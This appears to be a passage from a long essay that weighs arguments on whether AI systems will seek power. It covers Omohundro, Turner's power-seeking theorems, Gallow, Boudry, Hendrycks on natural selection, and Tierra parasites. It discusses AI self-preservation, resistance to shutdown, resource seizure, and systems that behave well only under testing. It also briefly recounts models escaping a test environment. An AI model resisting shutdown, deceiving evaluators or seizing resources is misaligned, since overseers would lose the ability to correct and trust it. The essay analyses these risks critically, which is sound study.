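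The robot has a similar reason to protect its goal. If someone altered it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, and it still cares only about chess when it decides whether to allow the change. There are exceptions. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products if it would otherwise achieve almost nothing.

A game-playing machine has reason to improve itself because it need develop a better search algorithm only once to benefit in every later game. Bostrom gives the same kind of reason for seeking better technology. Omohundro counts consistent preferences among the improvements. In his talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles forever, paying for petrol without ending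 up any better off by his own standards. A machine that could inspect its own design would have reason to remove preferences like these before anyone exploited them.

Of the items on the list, acquiring resources leads most directly to rivalry. More processors let the robot search more moves, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to act early, because it can then use the resources for longer and keep them from others. Greater efficiency reduces its need for more resources to some extent, because it can get more chess out of each joule. But a robot that aims to win as many games as possible can always use more energy.

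All these inferences describe what would help achieve a goal if nothing else counted against it. Omohundro compares his robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess, and recommends building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws. So he claims that a harmless-sounding goal is not enough to stop an AI from robbing banks, not that every AI will do so.

### Counting the goals

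A small calculation gives the argument some support. Suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know what the machine values, so we assign the four outcomes different values at random. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 999 outcomes, it would be best in 999 cases out of 1,000.

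Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, that average depends only on where it settles. An agent that is switched off can never leave that state, so switching off rules out settling anywhere else.

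The theorem that "most" reward functions favour staying on counts the ways of reassigning a reward function's numbers to different states. For any reward function, if the agent can settle in at least two states other than off, more of these rearrangements make it best to end up in one of those states than to end up off. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If going left means being eaten at once and going right keeps thousands of final situations within reach, most reward functions favour going right, even though few of them concern eating dots.

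Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state with one possible outcome has a power of 1/2. A choice between two outcomes raises it to 2/3, because the agent can take the better one, and a choice among three raises it to 3/4. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states with more power.

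Seeking power in this sense is not always the best choice. In an example from Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. Power is an average over goals, so one state can have more power than another because it is much better for a few goals, even if the other is slightly better for many.

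Staying on still usually wins if we count what happens in the world after the machine is off, instead of treating "off" as a single outcome. Suppose that being off leads to one of three equally likely outcomes, that staying on lets the machine choose among three others, and that all six have values drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The machine can then expect the average of three values if it is off and gets the best of three if it stays on. Staying on wins in 5 cases out of 6, more often than when "off" was a single outcome. The advantage comes from the machine's ability to choose, since having more possible futures without a choice among them would not provide it.

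The weak point is the assumption that every rearrangement counts equally, which makes a robot that values coffee no likelier than one that values standing in a particular corner. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that some rearrangements may be much likelier in practice than others. If developers reliably made "off when asked" the most valuable outcome, the machine would choose it every time without contradicting the theorem. The proof also covers only perfect planners in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but real AI systems are neither perfect planners nor fully informed.

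Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. A machine could keep its options open without necessarily doing so, for example by learning to code or making friends.

### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument and finds much less convergence. Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. A machine told to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources on the way, since that would only delay the delivery.

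Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who assigns a value to every complete way the world could turn out. The values are random, independent, and spread symmetrically around the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts, such as robbing a bank and leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The money might help her, but she is as likely to dislike having robbed a bank as to like it.

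Convergence reappears when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. There is a four in five chance that her favourite comes after the first day, so she will probably wait on day one. This is Turner's count again, and Gallow agrees that Sia will lean towards acts that leave her more choices. He also finds that she will lean towards acts with more predictable results and, in many cases, towards keeping her current desires, but he finds no general lean towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

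A preference for options that leave more choices for later can even make an agent less likely to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and lives, she faces the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine rounds, she has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely, she will probably pull it. Gallow adds that an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

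Much of Gallow's result comes from assuming that the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent. If we learn that she loves a world with a hundred paperclips, we still know nothing about how she would feel about one with a hundred and one. The goals people give machines have more structure. A coffee robot values all the worlds in which the coffee arrives and is indifferent to most of what happened on the way, so it has reason to take means that make coffee more likely. But once we assume this sort of structure, we are no longer ignorant about the machine's goals, and we have to ask which goals developers actually produce. Gallow likewise concludes that assessing the dangers requires empirical work.

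The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position between Gallow and Bostrom in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot say which of two options gives more power until we know the goal. A fleet of ships is worth more than a laboratory to a trader and less to a chemist. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would presumably include both the ships and the laboratory. If the chess robot is weak, then, its particular goal may be a better guide to its behaviour than the general usefulness of power, but if it were close to controlling everything, it would have reason to take full control under a much wider range of goals.

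Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that promoting a goal means making it more likely, but raising its probability from 98% to 99% may not be worth much trouble. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the dangerous kind of convergence. The objection has less force against a machine built to maximise a probability, since another percentage point is always worth having if the machine can get it without giving up anything else it cares about.

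### Whether a goal gives a reason to keep it

Gallow accepts that Sia will often protect her desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to do so. It requires only that an agent take the means to the goals it has. Suppose a robot pursues coffee until noon, then changes its goal to tea and pursues that. It has never neglected the means to a goal it held at the time, so it has not been irrational.

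The objection fits a common view of practical reason. Way defends a version of it in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, on which a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. A man who plans to run a marathon but won't train can meet this requirement by giving up the marathon.

But the robot has to decide before noon, while it still wants coffee. If it ranks its actions by how much coffee they are likely to produce, switching to tea ranks low, and it will not switch. Gallow gets a similar result in a simple case where Sia's desires are picked at random. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between A and B, or change them, after which she is certain to choose A. The three possible results are keeping her desires and choosing A, keeping them and choosing B, and changing them and choosing A. Each is equally likely to be the one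 she now likes best, so she has a two in three chance of keeping her desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler may therefore be right that changing one's goals is not in itself irrational, while Omohundro is right about how a machine that maximises expected chess would behave. How closely real AI systems resemble such a machine is an open question. A system that did not mind having its goals changed would have one less reason to fight developers who wanted to correct it, though it might still have a reason to compete with them for resources such as electricity.

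### Goals that end when someone says so

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the whole argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In an essay for Human Progress, he contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next, with the narrow goals of programs. A chess engine has the goal of winning, but no engine resists being rebooted when it is about to deliver checkmate. Boudry says developers should give AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals, which apply while the system is running and are subject to further instructions. They could also add a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown.

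The chess engine is a good counterexample to the claim that having a goal is enough to give a system a reason to compete. It searches only over moves on a board, so it can't consider how to avoid being switched off. Omohundro's robot can, because its plans can involve plugs, roboticists and banks. A system that writes and runs code on the internet is somewhere between the two.

Conditional goals would help, but giving zero reward for detected resistance to shutdown might not be enough. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for being shut down first. If nine out of ten acts of resistance are detected, resisting brings an average reward of 0.1, compared with 0 for complying. A penalty of −1 for detected resistance would lower that average to −0.8, making compliance the better choice. Developers would still have to define resistance well enough to cover quiet methods, such as making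 a backup in advance or persuading the operator not to press the button. They would also have to avoid rewarding compliance so much that the machine tried to get itself shut down.

Boudry says it would be foolish to build an AI that resists its own maker, which is LeCun's point about cars and brakes. This is good advice, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what will be built, because developers may fail to give a system the goal they intended, and a customer may want an agent that keeps working despite obstacles.

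Boudry repeats in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would otherwise sit idle forever. One reader answered that developers now have agents that pursue goals, and that the time these agents can spend on a task is growing quickly. Another pointed to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident counts against the idea that a goal set from outside keeps a system from harming third parties, though it doesn't show that the models had a drive to survive. Boudry accepts that programs copying themselves in the wild could evolve lasting drives of their own, but instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even without evolution.

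### Why a reason to take is not yet a reason to fight

An agent with good reason to want its neighbour's resources may still do better by negotiating. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational rivals should usually be able to settle, and why they sometimes fight anyway.

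Suppose two machines, A and B, want the same group of processors. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.7, and each side loses a tenth of the prize's value to damage and wasted electricity. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A does better by settling if it gets more than 0.6, and B does if it gets more than 0.2, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. This range is 0.2 wide because a settlement saves the 0.1 that each side would lose in a fight.

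Unlike the animals in the Hawk–Dove game, machines that can talk and divide a prize can make agreements. But Fearon's result requires them to agree roughly on who would win, and each side may know things the other doesn't. Suppose A still thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B has found a flaw in A's defences and thinks that B would win with probability 0.6. A will not accept less than 0.6 of the prize, and B will not accept less than 0.5. No split satisfies both, because those shares add up to 1.1. B could reveal the flaw, but then A would repair it. If B only claimed to have found a flaw, A would have little reason to believe it, because B would have reason to make that claim even if it were false.

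Agreements also fail when one side cannot trust the other to keep them. Suppose both sides know that A is growing stronger and will soon be able to win a fight with probability 0.95. Fighting will then be worth 0.85 to A, so B can expect to keep at most 0.15 of the prize, whereas it can get 0.2 on average by fighting now. A might promise never to reopen the deal, but if nobody can enforce the promise, B has reason to attack before A grows stronger, unless A can give it enough in the meantime to make up the difference.

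Some of these problems might be easier for machines than for governments. One program could show another its code, although with a large neural network the other side would have to work out what billions of weights will do and check that it had seen the copy actually running. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a way to make threats believable, in which a machine adds to its own goals that of punishing anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and then lets its rivals see the change. But a machine that can quickly copy itself or improve its own software can change the balance of power faster than an army can, which makes bargaining harder because its rivals have less reason to rely on its promises.

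A settlement may also be poor for the weaker side. If A would win with probability 0.99 and each side lost the equivalent of a hundredth of the prize by fighting, war would be worth 0.98 of the prize to A and nothing to B. Any split that gave A between 98% and 100% would then be at least as good for both as war. People might never have to fight a far stronger machine, because they would gain nothing by refusing its terms. They would be better off if they could produce something the machine needed and could not get more easily by other means.

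## Selection of AI systems by companies, buyers and armies

People might stop copying machines whose goals make them dangerous rivals, or they might copy those machines more because they make money or win battles. The idea that machines evolve dates back to at least 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

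Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued for a similar prediction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection acts on AI systems.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits, and what makes animals generous to one another would not make AIs generous to people.
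4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a thing's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow both. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish by this definition, and so is a combine harvester. People fear systems that deceive them, resist shutdown or gather power, so Hendrycks needs to show that selection favours those traits in particular.

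### From competing products to selfish machines

AI development plausibly meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers start from old weights or reuse old designs and training data. They also spread at different rates because buyers prefer some to others and rival companies imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. After Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, Microsoft turned to a new browser, Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology.

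Lewontin's conditions are so general, though, that meeting them is little evidence of danger. Hendrycks himself lists languages, car designs and political parties among the things that meet them. He thinks AI is different because car designs are not agents and political parties cannot exist without people.

Hendrycks relies partly on history to show that competition weakens control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor expected. At each step companies accepted less understanding in exchange for better performance. So competition can reduce people's control over AI systems, but this history is not evidence that the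 systems are becoming more selfish, since AlphaZero is no more power-seeking than Deep Blue was.

Hendrycks expects customers to give up more control later. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year may stop checking them, then give the AI a bank account and a vague instruction to run the next campaign. A less scrupulous company might replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI would have every option a law-abiding one has, plus some profitable illegal ones. If fines are rare or small, it will tend to earn more, and other companies will want one like it.

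Armies may find it even harder to refuse. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are sure to lose a war unless they give their weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10% risk of losing control of them. If autonomy would otherwise guarantee victory, it is the better choice unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as losing the war. The enemy can make the same calculation. If both sides take the risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither has gained an advantage. The numbers are invented, but the dilemma is familiar. It can arise whenever commanders accept a risk because their rivals do, even if the weapons themselves aren't selfish.

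The step from competition to selfish traits is the hardest to support. Hendrycks's best example compares two otherwise similar systems, one that is easy to turn off and one so entangled in daily operations that turning it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be in use in ten years. This is true even if the system has no wish to survive. Banks still run decades-old software for much the same reason. An AI that could plan might deliberately make itself hard to remove, but it would need a reason to, and Hendrycks's example doesn't include one.

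### Whether kinship or reciprocity would protect people

Hendrycks doubts that an evolved AI would be generous to us, even though natural selection can also produce generosity, as it did in sterile ants that raise their sisters and people who return favours. Reciprocity lasts only as long as each side has something worth returning. He says people cooperate with other people and rarely with ravens because ravens can do little for us, and we might be able to do just as little for a far more capable machine.

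Hendrycks may be right that reciprocity would fail in a world where machines run everything. Until then, people supply the electricity and decide which systems to copy, so an AI's fitness depends heavily on them. The failure of reciprocity therefore cannot explain how people would lose control in the first place, and Hendrycks has to explain that by competition.

Kinship looks even less likely to make AIs treat people well. Hamilton's rule requires rb > c for altruism to evolve, and relatedness, r, between a person and a neural network is effectively zero. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but at r = 0 this doesn't affect his conclusion.) He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Kinship might even make matters worse, by leading AIs to favour one another. He says selection between groups might do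 the same. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious to others, and a group made up only of AIs would have no reason to admit people who slowed it down.

Dogs are no more closely related to us than cows are, but we treat dogs much better because people who wanted companions and helpers bred them for generations.

### What a model would have to include

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks needed a model but had offered a series of verbal arguments. Evolutionary biology and economics use many models, and Cowen thought that someone who put the probability of doom above 80% should have built one.

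Cowen wanted any such model to include the fact that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doesn't want to hire ruthless research assistants, and he doubts that most other people do. He also wanted it to include contracts, since economists know a good deal about getting work out of agents whose interests differ from their employer's.

Suppose a job brings in 10 on average if the agent works carefully and 4 if it doesn't, and careful work costs the agent 3. The agent pays the owner a fixed 5 and keeps whatever the job brings in. Careful work then leaves it with 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 and careless work with 4 − 5 = −1, so it has reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. This works best if the agent doesn't mind risk, because a risk-averse agent would want a guaranteed wage, which weakens the incentive. The machine would also have to want the money,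 and the payment would have to reflect any harm the job did to other people.

Hendrycks does cite one piece of mathematics that could be a starting point. George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on the Hawk contests, published an equation in 1970 for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the last term, E means an average over individuals, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies.

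Take two lineages, that is, two lines of systems linked by copying or descent. One scores 0.2 for docility and the other 0.8, so the mean is 0.5. If copies are exact, the last term is zero. Suppose the less docile system leaves one copy and the more docile one leaves three, an average of two. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

(1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8)/2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3

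Dividing by the average number of copies gives a rise in docility of 0.15. If the copy numbers are swapped, docility falls by 0.15.

| Copies left by the 0.2 lineage | Copies left by the 0.8 lineage | Cov(w, z) | Change in mean docility | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.3 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

Both rows satisfy Lewontin's conditions. The direction of selection depends entirely on what people (or anything else that controls copying) reward. In the first row, a second round with the same ratio would raise the mean to 0.74, but selection alone could never raise it above 0.8. To go higher, someone would have to produce a more docile variant.

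The last term matters more for AI than for animals, because developers can change a system after copying it. If the market rewards the less docile lineage, as in the second row, but developers retrain every copy to be 0.1 more docile than its parent, mean docility falls by only 0.05, to 0.45. Retraining each copy to be 0.15 more docile would cancel the selection, but developers would have to keep doing this for as long as the market favored less docile systems.

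Price's equation describes how the average of a trait changes in a population, but it cannot predict which systems companies will copy, so it doesn't give Cowen the model he asked for. It does help locate his disagreement with Hendrycks, which is about which traits selection will favor. Cowen expects buyers to favor docile systems, while Hendrycks expects competition to favor ruthless ones.

### Breeding dogs

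In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI companies to dog breeders. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way, and people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), yet it often produces the opposite of selfishness.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. AI development is therefore controlled selection, in which people decide which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that uncontrolled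 selection, among systems that copied themselves without permission, would be dangerous.

They object mainly that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he argues that it applies to AI, he means only that Lewontin's conditions hold, and these can hold whoever or whatever does the selecting. When he argues that it produces selfishness, his examples are flukes, cuckoos and lions that kill other males' cubs, all products of selection that nobody directed. His conclusion follows only if AI development is more like the evolution of wild animals than like the breeding of dogs.

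Hendrycks had anticipated something like this in an appendix, where he sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection because people who are nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company makes a system more ruthless to avoid bankruptcy, he would call that natural selection acting through the company. He also notes that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology.

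Boudry and Friederich accept the point about biology but say that the distinction between selective breeding and natural selection matters a great deal for predicting traits. They are right, because even a breeder forced to follow the market selects for what buyers want, and buyers want different traits in an AI from those that help a lion survive on the savannah. Hendrycks is also right that putting a person in charge of selection doesn't guarantee that the person's values guide it. But his argument holds only as a claim about particular markets, and he would have to show for each one that buyers favour ruthless systems.

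Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison with dogs is less reassuring than it seems. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, whether or not it is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and such dogs sometimes injure their owners. If an army copied only its most lethal drones, it would fully control their reproduction and end up with very lethal drones.

A dog's owner is among the people most likely to suffer if the dog bites, but a company that buys a persuasive sales program may never meet the customers it misleads, so the company has less reason to get rid of it.

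### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. He calls this range of possibilities a Darwinian space. Antelopes would be close to its most Darwinian corner. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without producing new variants. The table places AI development along the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich list, though they mainly discuss copying, large leaps, borrowing and foresight.

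| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with rare errors that supply new variants | Practically exact for stored weights; new variants come mostly from developers |
| Reproductive specialisation | Eggs and sperm pass on genes, and the rest of the body does not | Developers copy stored weights; a running copy usually passes on nothing it learns |
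| Smoothness | Small changes usually make small differences to success | Developers can replace a whole design at once |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own features | The system's features, but also its owner's money and market position |
| Inheritance | From a few parents to their offspring | Also between rivals, which borrow one another's ideas |
| Foresight | None | Developers plan many of the variants, and people choose among the results |

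Novelty arises differently in AI systems than in living things. Cells with nuclei make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy, and evolution depends on those errors. A computer can copy a file of weights without error, and any errors that do occur are unlikely to improve the model. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never says where the variation in AI systems will come from. If it comes from engineers who know roughly what they want, evolution no longer depends on lucky accidents.

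Companies also copy one another's methods, which weakens the comparison with Darwinian rivalry. Copying mixes the lineages, making it hard to say which one is winning. Bacteria swap genes too, so copying doesn't rule out evolution in AI. But a trait that helps a system spread at its rivals' expense gives it less of an advantage if those rivals can soon copy it.

An AI system's success also depends on its owner's market position. Internet Explorer spread partly because Microsoft made it hard to remove, and a worse AI might spread for the same reason. The more success depends on the owner, the less selection shapes the system itself.

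Most of these features affect how quickly selection works or how much it can produce. Foresight can also change the direction of selection, which is why Boudry and Friederich treat it as the most important. A developer can notice that its AI systems are becoming too aggressive and act, if competitors leave it enough time and money, whereas a lion cannot notice that its species is becoming too violent and breed from the gentler males.

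### Aeroplanes and reactors

Whether competition leaves developers that freedom is partly a historical question. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where companies have competed for decades and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can ruin itself. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

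Nuclear power is the other example. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, and some analysts think it is now over-regulated. People who live near a reactor bear much of the risk whether or not they buy its electricity, so customers' concern for their own safety can't fully explain this record, and regulation and liability must account for much of it.

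Hendrycks also uses aviation as a model for AI regulation. He cites a 95% fall in deaths in American commercial aviation over twenty years, and credits the agency that must approve new aircraft before they fly. But he adds that aviation's rules "are written in blood", meaning that most of them followed accidents, and thinks that AI rules need to come before any accidents. He and his critics therefore agree that competition is compatible with safety when someone enforces safety, but disagree about how likely such enforcement is for AI.

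Boudry and Friederich admit two reasons for doubt. First, regulators can work through the fairly short list of ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in ways nobody has listed. Second, engineers understand reactors far better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders succeeded without understanding genes, but they mention that breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. A breeder who finds a poisonous potato can throw away the crop. Discovering a hidden fault in a widely used AI could be more expensive, so its owner might prefer not to look for one.

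### What training and markets reward

Training shapes what an AI system does before anyone chooses among finished systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. A company might train a model to be honest and then lose its customers to a company whose model flatters them.

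What a system is rewarded for can matter more than how much competition it faces. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that systems may become spiteful if people select them for doing better than others instead of for doing well. Suppose an action costs a trading program $1 and its rival $3. In the same market and against the same rival, a program scored on its own profit would avoid the action, but one scored on its lead over the rival would take it, because its lead would grow by $2. The paper acknowledges that it is still largely an open question whether real AI systems trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict.

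The outcome of selection also depends on the starting population, as it does in dog breeding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of AI agents played a repeated game. Cooperation required individual sacrifice but benefited everyone, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Agents based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%. These were 2024 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. But the same selection process produced different outcomes in the three populations, which is evidence against the view that selection pushes all systems towards selfishness.

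*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests more directly what markets reward. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another AI model, playing an audience of twenty characters, compared the messages two at a time. El and Zou then trained the two models to produce more messages like the ones the majority preferred. In a variant, the two models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

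Training mostly made the messages more popular and less honest. El and Zou used another model to check for five kinds of harmful content, such as misrepresenting a product or inventing facts about the news. Harmful content increased in eighteen of twenty comparisons, which covered each kind of harm for two writing models and two training methods. In Qwen's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% of messages to 4.79%. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained version 56% of the time.

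The increases sound larger when El and Zou express them as percentages of the starting rate. They report a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation, for example, although more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Dishonesty and success were also less closely linked than the headline suggests. One method raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% but improved its rate of winning customers by less than 0.1 percentage points. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%, so pleasing an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

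### Whether a system could hide from its breeders

If breeders remove aggressive animals, an animal that understood their purpose might pretend to be gentle. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise behave well in tests until its owners released it. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood its situation well would try this. But they say the objection threatens to be circular, because Hendrycks set out to explain how selection would make AIs selfish, and a system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish.

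The charge is fair against the story of the scheming AI. Such an AI might exist, perhaps because training gave it a goal that it had to survive to pursue, but then selection did not create the motive. Hendrycks's comparison with people has the same weakness. He notes that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment. That explains how a selfish trait can last, but the people in his example were already aggressive.

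Hendrycks also describes how AI systems could come to look safe without trying to. A green pit viper looks like a vine because birds landed near the snakes they failed to notice, and no viper planned it. In the same way, people can delete the systems that look dangerous and keep the ones that look safe. This only requires the systems to differ in how safe they look to the people choosing.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 60 always behave well, 10 behave well only when someone is checking, and 30 misbehave openly. The 10 need not be planning to deceive anyone, since the tests may happen not to cover the situations in which they misbehave. Developers delete the 30 and copy the rest until there are 100 again. Selecting for apparent docility in this way raises the share that always behave well from 60% to about 86%, but it also raises the share that only appear well behaved from 10%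 to about 14%. Repeating the same test would not reduce the second share.

The systems that only seem well behaved need an advantage to overtake the others. Suppose that cutting corners when nobody is checking makes them more profitable, so that each leaves 10% more copies per round than a truly well-behaved system. They start at a sixth of the others' number, so they become the majority after 19 rounds, since 1.1^19 is just over 6. This happens without any of them wanting anything for its own sake, so the argument is no longer circular.

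This kind of selection spreads any misbehaviour that is rewarded and goes unnoticed. A sales program might exaggerate, as in El and Zou's experiment, where nothing suggests that the models began with any interest in surviving. A coding program might fake its test results. Neither behaviour amounts to seeking power. Selection might go on to favour systems that are hard to shut down or that gather resources, but only if those traits were also rewarded and unnoticed. Hendrycks gives reasons to think that they could be, but little evidence that they are.

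Boudry and Friederich also argue that selfishness could build up gradually over many generations of AI systems only if developers failed to respond at every stage. That condition still applies in the example, where developers have 19 rounds in which to notice. If they used a better test to catch and remove one in ten of the disguised systems in each round, the systems' advantage would shrink from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and they would slowly die out. But the test would have to be of a different kind from the one the systems had already passed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because they had software that reduced emissions during the tests. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road.

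## Programs that copy themselves without permission

A company that finds a fault in its AI can stop copying the faulty version, but that doesn't work on a program that copies itself. When no one controls the copying, the programs that copy themselves most successfully become common, whether or not anyone wants them. Researchers have observed this since 1990 in small simulated worlds, using programs far too simple to have goals.

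### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, a simulated computer that held a population of short programs. The programs needed processor time and memory, which *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* compares to energy and space. Ray wrote the first program by hand, and it could only copy itself. It reserved a free block of memory, copied its instructions into it one by one, and split off the result as a new program with its own processor time. Random errors produced variants.

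Tierra did not let programs overwrite living competitors, according to *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023), and once memory was full it removed the oldest programs to make room for new ones. It could also remove programs early if they made many errors, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Ray set the programs no task, so a program's fitness was the number of copies it made before Tierra removed it.

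The programs soon evolved a streamlined version of Ray's original copying method, which let them reproduce faster. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) recounts that short programs then appeared that could reproduce only with the help of longer ones. These parasites exploited the way Tierra handled jumps between pieces of code. A jump instruction gave a short pattern, called a template, and the processor carried on from a matching pattern nearby. The match was usually inside the same program, but it could also be in a neighbour, so a mutant that had lost its copying code could use a neighbour's instead. Tierra stopped programs from altering one another's code but not from running it. A parasite had less code to copy, so it could reproduce faster than its host, although it could not reproduce at all where hosts were scarce.

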